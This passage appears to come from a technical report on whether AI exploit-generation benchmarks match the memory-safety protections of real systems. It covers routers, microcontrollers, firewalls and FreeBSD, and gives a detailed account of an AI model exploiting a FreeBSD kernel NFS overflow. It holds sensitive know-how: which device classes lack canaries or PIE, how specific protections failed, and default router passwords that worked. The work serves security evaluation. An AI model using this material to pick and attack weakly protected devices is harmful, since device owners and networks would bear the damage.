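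How far a test falls short of current defaults depends on the system it is compared with. Suppose an agent exploits a Linux program that has random addresses and canaries but no check on function pointers. The result applies almost directly to Ubuntu servers. It applies less to Microsoft's programs on Windows 11, because nearly all of them check function pointers and the attack would also have to be rewritten for a different operating system.

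### Counting the differences from an Ubuntu package

The table compares a program from an official Ubuntu 26.04 package with ExploitGym's two settings for programs.

| Protection | Ubuntu package | ExploitGym baseline | ExploitGym protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASLR | On | Off | On |
| PIE | On | Off | On |
| Stack canaries | Strong variant | Off | On, possibly a weaker variant |
| Non-executable memory | On | Not reported | Not reported |
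| RELRO | Full | Not reported | Not reported |
| FORTIFY_SOURCE | Level 3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Stack-clash protection | On | Not reported | Not reported |
| Shadow stack | Not enforced | Not reported, very probably off | Not reported, very probably off |

The baseline differs from the package in three protections for certain, and in seven if all the unreported ones are off. The protected setting differs in none for certain and in four at most, though its canaries may also differ in strength. If each protection counts equally, the protected run is three protections closer to a real Ubuntu program than the baseline is.

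### Why the count misleads

Counting protections gives each one equal weight, although how much one matters depends on the flaw. In CyberBinGym, a canary stopped the stack overflow that Codex had exploited in one baseline program. The agent found no way to read the canary's value, and it couldn't work the value out piece by piece because the program drew a new one for every connection. RELRO and FORTIFY_SOURCE were also on in that program, but according to the agent's record, the canary was the obstacle.

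In the two rebuilt programs that Codex did exploit, the attacks changed data that neither canaries nor RELRO protect, so those two protections had no effect. A hardening profile with the same number of protections could have stopped both attacks if it had included a different one.

Protections marked "on" in the matrix also vary in strength. "On" can mean 28 random bits for a small Linux library or 17 for a Windows program, and a protection that is on may do little in practice. Shehada and Qian list kernel address randomization among the protections that were on, but they cite earlier research that found a way around it on Pixel phones. The test setting still matches what Pixel owners have, including this weakness.

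Protections also multiply each other's effect until a leak removes one of them. Suppose an attacker on a recent Mac has to guess a program's address, which had 11.6 random bits when measured on the M1, and a 4-bit memory tag. If the guesses are independent, both are right about once in 50,000 tries. If a second flaw reveals the address, the attacker has to guess only the tag, and the chance rises to 1 in 16. Targets with and without the second flaw would have the same row in the matrix.

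A better comparison would therefore start with the flaw. The evaluator would list the protections that could stop an attacker from using it to take control of the program, then check which of them the deployed system enforces. For a stack overflow, these are canaries, random addresses and checks on return addresses. For a heap overflow, the list would omit canaries and add memory tagging where it exists.

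### Does an unprotected target misrepresent real systems?

A score from an unprotected target overstates what a model could do to real systems if those systems enforce their default protections, machines in use keep them on, and the protections change whether an attack succeeds. Lee and Brumley rely on the third condition when they argue that an evaluation with deployed protections off measures a different capability.

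The best objection to comparing the tests with defaults is that a default often covers less than its name suggests, as with shadow stacks on Ubuntu and Control Flow Guard in third-party Windows programs. Real systems may therefore lack the newer control-flow checks, but that does little to justify ExploitGym's baseline, which turns off ASLR and canaries, both standard in the main Linux distributions.

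Many machines in use lack the protections that current operating systems turn on by default, as the next two sections describe, and an attacker choosing among millions of targets can look for those machines. An unprotected test program can therefore be a fair model of a particular group of targets, such as old network devices. But the evaluator has to say which group it represents, and a score on it still overstates the danger to an updated laptop.

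A machine with every protection turned on may still lack the fix for a known flaw. In eight cases that Shehada and Qian traced, a kernel fix reached a Pixel phone a median of 181 days after it became public. Before a phone gets the fix, its protections are the main obstacle to an attacker who has read the fix.

Far fewer exploits worked when the ExploitGym and CyberBinGym evaluations were repeated with protections on. But the re-runs covered only solved tasks, once each, so part of the fall is chance. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, grades defenses only on general evidence, on the grounds that no source tests a defense against attackers who use language models. Taken literally, this overlooks the two re-runs, though neither isolates the effect of a single protection.

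The evidence supports a weaker form of the premise. Some records, like that of the program with the canary, show a protection blocking the route that had worked before, but the size of the average effect remains uncertain.

Even if all three premises hold, an unprotected target can still be useful. It provides a baseline for protected runs, and developers can use it to see how bad a flaw could become if the protections around it failed. However, its score is not a forecast of attacks on real systems.

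Even with all the protections on, a test score doesn't predict how often attacks would succeed on deployed systems. Lee and Brumley warn against reading ExploitBench's results that way, although its targets have V8's default protections. A real attacker also has to deliver a payload that does something useful and stays hidden, and make it work when the victim's exact software version is uncertain, but ExploitBench doesn't measure either ability.

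### Do protections still matter against AI agents?

Mathias Payer, a software security researcher, argues in a 2026 blog post, *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, that AI agents "render tedious mitigations useless". He describes a chain of agents: one looks for possible flaws, the next finds out whether an input can reach them, another triggers them and the last builds the exploit. Each agent can run its work, see what went wrong and try again. People used to do each step by hand at great cost, and Payer expects exploits to become a cheap commodity.

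The post contains no measurements. Wang and colleagues conclude from theirs that standard protections still block most of the exploits that agents build, but are probably not enough on their own against AI-driven attacks. The two camps know each other's work, since Dawn Song, a co-author of both ExploitGym and CyberBinGym, wrote *Eternal War in Memory*, a 2013 survey of memory attacks and defenses, with Payer and others.

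Much of the disagreement is about what counts as "tedious". Some protections mainly slow an attacker down, such as low-entropy ASLR on a program that restarts after a crash. In one of CyberBinGym's two surviving exploits, Codex overcame the remaining uncertainty about addresses by connecting repeatedly. Payer's argument fits this case well, because an agent can keep retrying without getting bored.

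Other protections can make extra attempts useless. If the canary changes with every connection and the program never reveals it, a hundred more attempts bring the agent no closer. The 21 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agent triggered but did not fully exploit divide in a similar way. In 16 cases, the run ended because it reached a spending limit of $1,250. In the other five, the agent concluded that the flaw offered no way to take control, for example because it could damage only unused memory.

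Money may also explain why CyberBinGym and Aftershock had such different results, although both used a GPT-5.6 model.

| | CyberBinGym | Aftershock |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent had | Compiled programs only | Source code and the fix |
| Average cost per flaw | $28 (main run, all 100 tasks) | $715 (all 38 flaws) |
| Exploits with protections on | 2 of 20 | 17 of 38 |

The Android agent spent about 25 times as much per flaw and had much better information. The flaws also differ, and the 38 are ones the agent had already triggered, so the table can't separate the effects of these differences. Shehada and Qian also didn't run the agent with protections off, so their result shows that the default protections of an Android kernel don't stop a well-funded agent, but not how many more flaws it would have exploited without them.

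On the published evidence, Payer's claim is too broad for the protections as a group. Even Mythos Preview, the strongest model in ExploitGym, lost most of its exploits when protections were enabled. But those runs had a two-hour limit and a single attempt per task, and an attacker with a valuable target has no reason to stop there. Aftershock's median successful run took 14.3 hours and cost $321, a small price for control of a phone.

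## Embedded devices, routers and network appliances

An embedded device is a computer built for one job, such as a home router, a security camera or a factory pump controller. Its maker supplies all its software as a single bundle, called firmware, and the owner usually can't rebuild any part of it. The maker alone therefore decides which protections against exploitation the software is built with, and most makers leave out protections that every major Linux distribution builds into its packages.

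Researchers study firmware by downloading it from manufacturers' websites, unpacking it and checking each program file for signs of protections. This shows which protections the files were built with but not which ones the device enforces, so a device can be weaker than the percentage of protected files suggests.

### Firmware measurements

The largest of these studies, *Building Embedded Systems Like It's 1996* (Yu, Del Nin and colleagues, 2022), collected 18,020 firmware images from 38 makers, released between 1998 and 2021, and successfully unpacked 10,685 of them. These contained almost three million Linux programs and libraries. The study also ran the same checks on 34,000 files from Debian packages for comparison.

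*Rough Around the Edges*, a report by the security company Forescout, examines a much smaller but newer sample of five cellular routers. Routers of this kind connect electrical substations and oil fields to the internet. Each had the latest firmware available on 17 January 2024.

| Sample | Source | Canaries | PIE | RELRO | Non-executable memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All files from embedded devices, to 2021 | Yu and colleagues | 29.7% | 11.6% | 18.3% | 76.2% |
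| The same files, averaged by maker | Yu and colleagues | 10.7% | 16.5% | 5.2% | 41.5% |
| Routers only | Yu and colleagues | 4.1% | 11.0% | 8.0% | 58.5% |
| Programs on five industrial routers, 2024 | Forescout | 35% | 2.5% | 58% | 100% |
| Debian packages | Yu and colleagues | 85.3% | 94.0% | 98.1% | 99.7% |

The overall share of files with canaries, 29.7%, is misleadingly high. It falls to 3.28% without Synology and QNAP, which make network storage devices. Synology alone contributed 46% of all the files, and 43.6% of its files used canaries.

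Among the embedded programs that load shared libraries, 30.9% have canaries and 11.7% have PIE, so at least 57.4% have neither, even if no program has both. The corresponding Debian figure is at most 6%. In a program with neither, the 80-byte name from the earlier example overwrites the return address undetected, and the program's own code is at a fixed address.

Makers differ too much for home routers to be treated as one target population. AVM had canaries in 81.5% of its files, RELRO in 89.4% of its files and PIE in 90.8% of its programs, while eleven other makers had no canaries at all. Vom Dorp and Helmke (2022), in *Home Router Security Report 2022*, found a similar spread in firmware for 109 home routers from seven makers, downloaded on 31 March 2022. One maker consistently used all four protections in the table on almost all its devices, while the average device from three others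 had almost none.

The five industrial routers show the same split, and also how it relates to the age of the software.

| Maker | Linux kernel and its release date | Canaries in most programs | RELRO in most programs | PIE in most programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digi | 6.3, April 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Teltonika | 5.4.259, October 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Acksys | 4.9, July 2018 | No | Yes | No |
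| Unitronics | 3.18, October 2016 | No | No | No |
| MDEX | 3.10, April 2014 | No | No | No |

MDEX and Unitronics based their software on an older version of Teltonika's, so it lacked Teltonika's later improvements. Forescout concludes that a buffer overflow in almost any program on the Acksys, MDEX or Unitronics routers would very probably let an attacker run code.

### Measurements that seem to disagree

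Vom Dorp and Helmke found PIE in more than half of the files they examined, while Yu and colleagues found it in 11.6%. Most of the gap probably arises because Vom Dorp and Helmke included shared libraries, which are position-independent by definition, whereas Yu and colleagues counted only programs. Forescout's average for PIE was 75% with libraries and kernel modules included and 2.5% for programs alone. The figure for programs alone matters more to an attacker, because a program built without PIE loads its main code at a fixed address.

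Counting every file instead of only programs lowers the measured rate of non-executable memory, from 100% to 65% in Forescout's averages. Vom Dorp and Helmke explain that their checking tool can't detect this protection in kernel modules, the add-on pieces of the Linux kernel, and so reports it as missing.

In the large study, Yu and colleagues report that OpenWrt, an open-source system for routers, had no canaries, no RELRO and no PIE in any of its 191,200 files, which looks wrong. In *MIPS stack security and other problems*, a message to the project's mailing list, the OpenWrt developer Hauke went through a checking tool's output on a build for one family of routers. He listed only a few libraries without RELRO and one program without ASLR support, and said that "some" programs had no canary, so most of that build must have been protected. His build may have used its own settings, but the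 larger study's checks may also have failed on OpenWrt's files. Even if every OpenWrt file had canaries, the share of all files in the study with canaries would rise only from 29.7% to about 36%.

### Little sign of improvement

The Cyber Independent Testing Lab (CITL), which checks software for basic protections, concluded in 2019 that firmware was getting worse. It had examined 3,333,411 program files dating from 2003 to January 2019, from eight makers. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring the Security of IoT Devices*, CITL found that updates removed protections more often than they added them.

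Yu and colleagues, who included a CITL researcher, followed about 279,000 programs from the first version of a device's firmware to the last and found no change in protection in over 99.9% of them. Canaries appeared in 438 programs and disappeared from 284. The share of files with canaries rose in 83 devices and fell in 121, but new programs without canaries could produce that pattern even if no existing program lost them. "Moving backward" is too strong a description of these results, but they give no reason to expect the gap with Debian to close.

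Non-executable memory appears to be the exception. In Yu and colleagues' data, the share of files with it rose from almost nothing before 2010 to nearly 100% in the latest firmware. But OpenWrt supplied about 190,000 of the files from 2020 and 2021, and 99.9% of those had the protection, so the rise partly reflects a change in the sample. A year later, vom Dorp and Helmke still found 37 routers with little or no non-executable memory.

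Their report also shows that regular updates don't necessarily mean better protection. Of the 122 routers whose release dates they checked, 95 had received an update in the previous year. But more than 70% of the Linux kernels they found were versions the kernel's developers no longer supported, and protections were used about as often as in their 2020 report.

### Why the protections are missing

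Part of the gap comes from MIPS processors, an older design common in routers and other network equipment. Some of them can't run certain arithmetic instructions, so the Linux kernel imitated those instructions by placing small pieces of code on the program's stack and running them there, which required the stack to be executable. A 2016 kernel patch removed this requirement, but only devices with newer kernels benefit. Most of the 37 routers without non-executable memory were also MIPS devices.

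Makers told vom Dorp and Helmke that they weigh security alongside connections, speed, power use and availability when they choose a processor. A device keeps any weakness in its processor for as long as it is in use. MIPS can't be the whole explanation for the missing protections, though, because makers can use canaries and RELRO on MIPS, and MIPS programs were also the least likely to have those.

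Old build tools are a larger cause. Many makers assemble their firmware with Buildroot, a program that compiles a complete small Linux system. Buildroot didn't fully support canaries until 2013, eight years after GCC did. Yu and colleagues identified 690 firmware images built with it, most with versions from 2012 or earlier. On average, makers were using a version about five years old. A team that accepted every default would have produced firmware with no protections.

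Kernels lag just as far behind. The average kernel in the study was more than five years old when the device maker built it. None of the 2,062 kernels that Yu and colleagues could check for address randomization had it, and 2,048 were too old to support it. Kernel canaries had been available for longer, but makers included them in only 159 (21%) of the 753 kernels new enough to support them.

Makers also reuse compiled programs. Only 8.9% of the files in the study were unique, so the average file appeared in about 11 firmware images, and 11,232 files appeared in the products of more than one maker. A program compiled without protections keeps spreading until someone recompiles it. Reused software from chip makers can do the most damage. Yu and colleagues found 1,360 programs, on 369 devices, that came with software from the chip maker Realtek and contained a publicly known memory flaw. Canaries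 protected 3.5% of these programs and PIE 2.5%.

Parker Thompson, CITL's lead engineer, suggested in Decipher's *Data Shows IoT Security Is Moving Backward* that protections disappear when a team adds a new library, finds that it won't build with a hardening option on, and removes the option. He added that teams rarely test for the loss. Hauke's message describes a similar case, in which the program without ASLR support controls a DSL connection and no longer linked with the option on.

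It is less clear whether overhead is a good reason to leave the protections out. Thompson and his colleague Sarah Zatko called them easy to adopt, with "no downsides", in a study of 28 home routers quoted in Bitdefender's *Lack of basic security features in 28 popular routers*. Yu and colleagues measured the overhead on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small Arm computer. With all the protections on, standard test programs ran 10.9% slower and their files grew by 17.3%. Canaries caused more than half of the slowdown, while non-executable memory added no overhead.

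A maker of a cheap router with little storage might care about 17%. But the better makers sell into the same market. One of the 28 routers, the Linksys WRT32X, had canaries in 82% of its files and RELRO in 95%. Only 4% of its files supported ASLR, though, and no router in the study exceeded 9%.

### Microcontrollers with one shared memory

Many devices are too small to run Linux and use microcontrollers instead. A microcontroller is a chip that combines a simple processor with memory, often well under a megabyte. It runs either a single program or a small real-time operating system, which must respond within fixed times. Arm's Cortex-M is the most widely used family of 32-bit microcontrollers.

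Embedded systems often lack the hardware and operating system support that the usual protections depend on. In *Internet of Pwnable Things*, Wetzels (2017) surveyed 36 embedded operating systems and 51 embedded processor families to find out how often that support exists.

| Protection | What it needs | How many had it |
|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | A secure source of random numbers in the operating system | 41.7% of operating systems |
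| Non-executable memory | A processor that can tell code from data | 43.1% of processor families |
| ASLR | A random source, and a memory management unit | 47.1% of processor families had the unit |
| ASLR | Separate virtual memory for each program | 44.4% of operating systems |

A memory management unit translates the addresses a program uses into physical addresses, which lets the system place each program anywhere in physical memory. None of the most constrained operating systems in the survey supported virtual memory. Many embedded devices also have difficulty generating random numbers because they lack the mouse, keyboard and disk activity from which desktop computers collect randomness.

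The survey is nine years old and counts types of product, not devices sold. It also overstates support, because Wetzels recorded a feature as supported if an operating system had it on even one kind of processor.

Firmware often leaves available protections unused. *SoK: Where's the "up"?!* (Tan, Ma and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,797 firmware images for Cortex-M chips and found canaries in only one. Most Cortex-M chips have a memory protection unit, a simpler relative of the memory management unit. It can stop code from running in chosen regions of memory, but 1,773 of the images didn't use one. Another 19 used the version in Nordic's chips, which controls only reading and writing, so at most five images could have used such a unit to make their data non-executable.

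In 1,787 of the images, all the code runs with full control of the chip. Linux gives each program its own memory and blocks access to the kernel's, so an attacker who takes over a program normally has to attack the kernel next to control the whole system. On these microcontrollers, an attacker who exploits a flaw in the Bluetooth code controls everything else too, including the settings of the memory protection unit.

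Copying desktop protections onto such chips doesn't always help. Embedded systems often use a single canary value for the whole memory, fixed when the firmware is compiled or chosen once at start-up, so an attacker who reads it once knows it everywhere. RELRO can have no effect. *We just did not have that on the embedded system* (2025), an analysis of entries to a competition in securing microcontrollers, describes a team that turned it on for firmware with all its libraries compiled in. Such firmware normally has no table of library addresses to protect, and the compiler gave no warning that the option did nothing.

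Nordic's chips account for 81% of the images, partly because much of the firmware came from phone apps that update Bluetooth gadgets. The result is therefore more representative of fitness trackers and smart locks than of car brakes or medical pumps. Makers of brakes and pumps may use more protections, but their firmware is harder for outsiders to obtain.

### VPN gateways, firewalls and load balancers

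Companies also put appliances at the edge of their networks, such as VPN gateways that let employees connect from outside, firewalls that filter traffic, and load balancers that spread requests over several servers. These appliances accept connections from the whole internet, and an attacker who takes one over is already inside the network. They cost far more than home routers. Many run on server-class processors that support every protection in this comparison except those specific to Arm, so weak hardware is a poor reason to leave one unprotected.

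The firmware studies provide little evidence of how well makers use that hardware. Yu and colleagues report results for routers, switches, modems and controllers, but not for firewalls or VPN gateways. Encryption is part of the reason. Vom Dorp and Helmke excluded Huawei and Lancom because those companies encrypted their firmware or didn't offer it for download. In the larger study, 4,277 of the images that couldn't be unpacked were encrypted or not based on Linux.

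In 2016 an unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published attack tools taken from the Equation Group, a highly skilled and probably state-sponsored team. According to Wetzels, the tools included exploits for enterprise firewalls used in very sensitive environments, and none of the exploits had to bypass any protection. By then, desktop systems had used canaries, ASLR and non-executable memory for years.

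The Equation Group probably chose the easiest targets, so the leak doesn't show that every firewall was unprotected, and firmware from before 2016 is a weak guide to products sold in 2026. Without newer measurements, evaluators can't assume that an appliance has the same protections as a current Linux server just because it runs Linux on the same processor.

Even a well-protected operating system may depend on less protected code. Binarly's *Missing Mitigations* (2025) reports that UEFI firmware, which starts a computer before its operating system loads, lacks protections that are now common in almost all other software.

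### Attacks that don't corrupt memory

Protections against memory corruption are irrelevant to many attacks on these devices. In a command injection, a device inserts outside text into a command and runs it, which lets an attacker add a command of their own. Canaries, ASLR and shadow stacks don't stop this because the program is running as written.

Forescout, which runs decoy devices to watch attackers, often sees them use a flaw of this type in the web interface of TP-Link home routers. They use it to install variants of Mirai, malicious software that recruits devices into networks for further attacks. The original Mirai spread through factory-set passwords. Some routers still have such passwords. Vom Dorp and Helmke found passwords built into the firmware of 21 routers and could guess at least one on 12 of them. The guesses that worked were "admin", "root", "password" and "amazon".

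Official lists of exploited flaws mix memory corruption with other types, such as command injection. The best known is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which a command injection in a router and a buffer overflow in a VPN gateway each count as one entry. An entry records that attackers have used a flaw, but not how often, so a product's share of the entries doesn't measure its share of attacks. An evaluator would have to remove the entries that involve no memory corruption before using such a list to argue that a test of memory-corruption exploits covers real attacks on appliances.

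Memory corruption remains common. Tan and colleagues classified the bugs reported in Cortex-M software between 2017 and 2023, and more than half were failures to check data properly in communication code, such as Bluetooth and internet protocols. Attackers can reach that code from outside the device. Many of these bugs let an attacker read or write beyond a buffer, but some don't involve memory errors.

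Forescout describes a real counterpart to the 80-byte name. `pppd`, a program that sets up network connections, reserved 256 bytes for the name of the computer at the other end and failed to check the length properly. The open-source project fixed the flaw in 2020. MDEX and Teltonika had applied that fix, but Unitronics had written its own, which left the flaw in place. Forescout could still trigger the overflow when it ran the program from the latest Unitronics firmware available in January 2024. Unitronics firmware from February 2024 contains the correct fix. Until then, owners had a router with a flaw that its maker believed it had fixed, and most of the router's programs had neither canaries nor PIE to limit the consequences.

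### Which tests these devices resemble

ExploitGym's baseline run turns off canaries and PIE, which makes its targets much like the programs on a typical router. A baseline score is therefore more informative about routers than about current laptops or servers. However, the baseline also fixes library addresses, which a router's kernel may still randomize. Such a router falls between ExploitGym's two settings, and no test in the comparison matches it. On a 32-bit device, this randomization may make little difference because library addresses can be easy to guess.

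| Group | Closest test setting | Where the likeness fails |
|---|---|---|
| Routers from makers that skip most protections | ExploitGym's baseline | Processor type, possibly random library addresses, incomplete source code |
| Routers from the better makers | Between ExploitGym's baseline and protected runs | Processor type, often no PIE despite canaries and RELRO |
| Microcontrollers | None | No separate programs, no kernel boundary, often executable data |
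| VPN gateways, firewalls, load balancers | Unknown for most products; CyberBinGym for the lack of source code | Too few published measurements to say |

An exploit depends on the processor's instruction set. Apart from the Android test, the AI tests compared here ran on ordinary PC or server processors. Vom Dorp and Helmke identified the processors in most of their routers. All of these were Arm or MIPS chips, and all but one were 32-bit. An agent that has learned mostly from x86 exploits may do worse on MIPS even though the target has fewer protections, so a lower score there would reflect the agent's experience rather than the router's safety.

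Unlike a test target, a router on somebody else's network may restart slowly after a crash, or stay down until the owner restarts it. The attacker can still practise on a router of the same model, or run its programs in an emulator, as Forescout did with `pppd`. Home users rarely read their router's logs, so failed attempts are less likely to alert anyone than on a company's server.

Source code is partly available. Router makers use many of the same open-source components, whose code an attacker can read, but they also modify them. Four of Forescout's five routers ran systems derived from OpenWrt, and no more than 15% of the files in any of them matched a given OpenWrt release. An agent would therefore have the original source for much of the device, but only compiled code for the changes and the maker's own programs. That is less than ExploitGym gives its agents and more than CyberBinGym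 does.

The tests also count an exploit once, however many devices it would work on. If manufacturers ship the same binary in several products and compile it without PIE, its code loads at a fixed address, and an exploit for one product may need little change to work on the others.

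## Servers and desktops with less than default protection

A server or desktop has less than its operating system's default protection when the owner adds a program compiled with weaker options or keeps using a release after support ends. Some operating systems also have weaker defaults than the main Linux distributions. FreeBSD, a free Unix-like system popular on servers, is a well-documented example because an AI model exploited its kernel in 2026.

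### Programs from outside the package manager

A server may run hundreds of packages with the default protections and one program that lacks them because its administrator compiled it by hand. That program may also be the most exposed one. An attacker on the internet can reach only the programs that accept connections, and administrators sometimes compile these by hand to get a newer version, as in Kees Cook's example of nginx.

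A program compiled by hand may lack some of the default protections, depending on the compiler. On current Ubuntu it has them all, on Debian it lacks canaries and FORTIFY_SOURCE, and with the standard GCC release it also lacks PIE.

Customers can't rebuild commercial programs, so the programs' protections depend on how the supplier compiled them. A supplier that wants one file to run on many distributions often compiles it on an old release, so the file keeps that release's weaker settings. This may explain the oversized alignment that Krause found in Slack and VMware Workstation. On Windows, the supplier decides whether a program has Control Flow Guard.

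Some languages have their own defaults. The standard Go compiler, for example, has long produced Linux programs that load at a fixed address unless the developer asks for PIE. This is less dangerous than it would be in C, because Go checks array bounds while the program runs, so the 80-byte name could not overwrite a return address. The danger returns if a Go program includes C code or turns off these checks.

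*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found a memory-corruption flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart, even though it was written in a memory-safe language. Mythos Preview could not build a working exploit from the flaw.

Address randomization gives less protection to 32-bit programs, which are often old commercial software. A 32-bit program from a current Ubuntu package has canaries and PIE, but an attacker may need only a few hundred guesses to find a library's address. On FreeBSD, the attacker may not have to guess at all. According to FreeBSD's *Address Space Layout Randomization (ASLR)*, the system has turned on ASLR by default since version 13.2, but only for 64-bit architectures.

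### Releases past the end of support

Programs in an unsupported release keep the protections they were compiled with. For example, Ubuntu 16.04's packages have strong stack canaries but no PIE by default, so an attacker who overwrites a return address in one of them usually knows the address of its main code but not those of its libraries.

Unsupported systems also stop getting fixes, which probably matters more. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and tried to use each one to gain administrator rights. It could combine each flaw with others. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

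Carlini and colleagues state that all the exploits in their post worked with every defense turned on. If so, a machine that has all its default protections but lacks two years of kernel fixes is poorly protected against an attacker who already has an account on it.

That conclusion has two limits. Carlini and colleagues describe only two of the exploits in detail, and say both need a non-default setting, the right to configure networking. This right may be more common than they imply, because Debian and Fedora let ordinary users obtain it inside a user namespace. Mythos Preview also chose the 40 flaws itself, so its success rate isn't comparable with its much lower rate on ExploitGym's kernel tasks, where only the assigned flaw counted.

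The flaws in ExploitGym and ExploitBench all have fixes too, so even a target with full protections represents a machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

### FreeBSD's default protections

Praetorian, a security company, lists Netflix as a FreeBSD user. Netflix streams video from FreeBSD machines inside internet providers' networks. Juniper based its router and firewall software on FreeBSD. Companies that build products on FreeBSD can change its build options, so FreeBSD's defaults reliably describe only machines that run FreeBSD itself.

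The table compares programs in FreeBSD's base system, the part its developers maintain, with Ubuntu's packages. The FreeBSD column follows the version 15.1 manual page on FreeBSD's protections, *mitigations(7)*.

| Protection | FreeBSD base programs, 64-bit | Ubuntu 26.04 packages |
|---|---|---|
| ASLR | On | On |
| Stack canaries | Strong variant | Strong variant |
| Stack-clash protection | On where the compiler supports it | On |
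| RELRO | Partial | Full for programs, partial for libraries |
| FORTIFY_SOURCE | Off unless the builder asks, then up to level 2 | Level 3 |

FreeBSD's base programs are close to Debian's packages. They differ mainly in FORTIFY_SOURCE, which Debian sets to level 2.

Most of what a FreeBSD server runs, such as its web server or database, comes from third-party packages called ports. In 2019 the project switched these to the strong canary variant, a change jbeich (2019) proposed in *Mk/bsd.ssp.mk*. Only a few ports are built as PIE, according to a comparison by HardenedBSD, a rival project that promotes its stronger protections. The comparison dates from the development of FreeBSD 14, so the number may have risen since.

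For a time, ASLR on FreeBSD also failed to protect setuid programs, which need it most because they run with their owner's rights, usually an administrator's, whoever starts them. In June 2026, FreeBSD's *ASLR bypass for setuid executables via procctl(2)* (2026) disclosed that any local user could switch off ASLR for such a program in versions 14.3, 14.4 and 15.0. The system's settings would still have shown ASLR as on, but an attacker could have run the program at a predictable address.

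### Does FreeBSD ship without canaries and kernel randomization?

In their October 2026 paper, Bajaj and colleagues explain an AI system's success against FreeBSD by stating that the operating system "ships without stack canaries and without KASLR [kernel address randomization] by default". They conclude that exploiting FreeBSD takes little more than a working memory-corruption flaw. FreeBSD does ship without KASLR enabled, but it uses stack canaries by default.

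FreeBSD's manual lists no randomization of the kernel's own address (KASLR). Carlini and colleagues state that FreeBSD doesn't randomize it, and their exploit relied on kernel addresses that are the same on every copy of the release. Praetorian includes KASLR among FreeBSD's protections, but a working exploit that depends on its absence is better evidence. FreeBSD's developers had considered KASLR, and notes on their wiki page *Mitigation Techniques* raise insufficient entropy as a concern. Linux's KASLR has 9 bits of entropy, which gives that concern some support.

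The FreeBSD kernel does have canaries by default, through GCC's original option, `-fstack-protector`, according to the manual. Another flaw from 2026 let an ordinary user overflow a buffer on the kernel's stack. According to FreeBSD's advisory, the overflow corrupts a canary and crashes the machine instead of giving the user control, so Bajaj and colleagues' conclusion does not hold for that flaw. However, the advisory notes that a second flaw might reveal the canary's value, and the kernel on most processors uses a single value for all its functions.

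### The version that Mythos Preview attacked

Mythos Preview attacked the standard kernel of FreeBSD 14.4, according to *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, Anthropic's published report of the flaw. Percival's *14.4-RELEASE schedule* gives that version's release date as 10 March 2026, nine days before Anthropic reported the flaw on 19 March. The flaw dates from 2008.

The flaw was a stack buffer overflow in a kernel function that helps authenticate clients of NFS, a service for sharing files over a network. The function copied up to 400 bytes from a network message into a 128-byte buffer that was already partly full.

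The function had no canary because FreeBSD's kernel option adds canaries only to functions with character arrays, and the programmer had declared this function's array as integers. The kernel was at a fixed address, so the attacker didn't need a second flaw to find code to reuse. FreeBSD also automatically uses processor features that stop the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory, but these didn't apply because the exploit ran code already in the kernel.

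Version 14.4 therefore had canaries, but not in the function under attack, and it had no KASLR. A reader could easily miss this in Carlini and colleagues' description. They write that all their exploits ran against "the fully hardened system, with all defenses enabled", and then that every protection that would normally stop this overflow happened not to apply. Both statements can be true, because nobody had turned off any defenses. They add that, from the source code, they might have assumed a canary was there and judged the flaw unexploitable.

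According to the report to FreeBSD, the attack also needs an NFS server that has loaded an extra kernel module, which handles a form of secure login. A default FreeBSD installation doesn't load this module. Carlini and colleagues leave it out of their summary, which describes the attack as giving anyone full control of "a machine running NFS".

Carlini and colleagues write that no human helped Mythos after the first request to look for flaws, whereas an outside company had to guide Claude Opus 4.6 through an exploit of the same flaw. The flyingpenguin blog post *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* argues that Mythos merely recalled a 2007 fix to related code at MIT. That would weaken the claim about finding the flaw, but it would not change which protections the kernel lacked.

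### The same model against Linux

Mythos Preview also searched the Linux kernel and found many memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working remote exploit, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to Linux's layered defenses. The model did produce working exploits when it started with an ordinary account on the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two, three or four flaws to gain full control. Typically, one flaw revealed a kernel address and another allowed a write to it.

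This is the closest thing to a comparison of one AI attacker against two sets of default protections, but it isn't controlled. The FreeBSD flaw was unusually simple, and a similar overflow in Linux, had one existed, might also have been exploitable. Still, the Linux attacks used extra flaws for steps that the FreeBSD attack could skip because FreeBSD's kernel addresses were already known.

### FreeBSD's response

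FreeBSD released a patch on 25 March, six days after Anthropic's report. In May its developers switched the kernel to the strong canary variant. Johnston (2026) reports in *kernel*, the note accompanying the change, that this raised the number of covered functions from about 1,500 to about 9,000, not counting kernel modules. Johnston writes that the stronger option would have made the NFS flaw and a second flaw from 2026 harder to exploit. The option adds about 350 KB to the kernel's code.

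The developers added the change to the version 15 branch in June. FreeBSD 15.2, the first version to branch off after that, is scheduled for release on 8 December 2026. The March patch fixes the NFS flaw in older versions but doesn't add canaries to other functions.

FreeBSD machines therefore belong to different target populations depending on their version, even though most of their settings are the same. A test on a 14.4 kernel in December 2026 would fairly represent machines still running that version, and support for 14.4 ends on 31 December under Percival's schedule.

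### Containers in production

Many companies run their server software in containers. A containerised program gets some of its protections from its image and some from the host, and different teams often control the two.

| Protection | What the image decides | What the host decides |
|---|---|---|
| Canaries, FORTIFY_SOURCE, RELRO | How the programs and libraries were compiled | Nothing |
| ASLR | Whether the main program is position-independent, and its alignment | Whether ASLR is on, and the number of random bits |
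| Non-executable memory | Whether a program asks for an executable stack | Whether the processor and kernel enforce it |
| Shadow stack | Compatibility marks, and whether the C library turns it on | Whether the processor and kernel support it |
| Kernel protections, user namespaces | Nothing | All of it |

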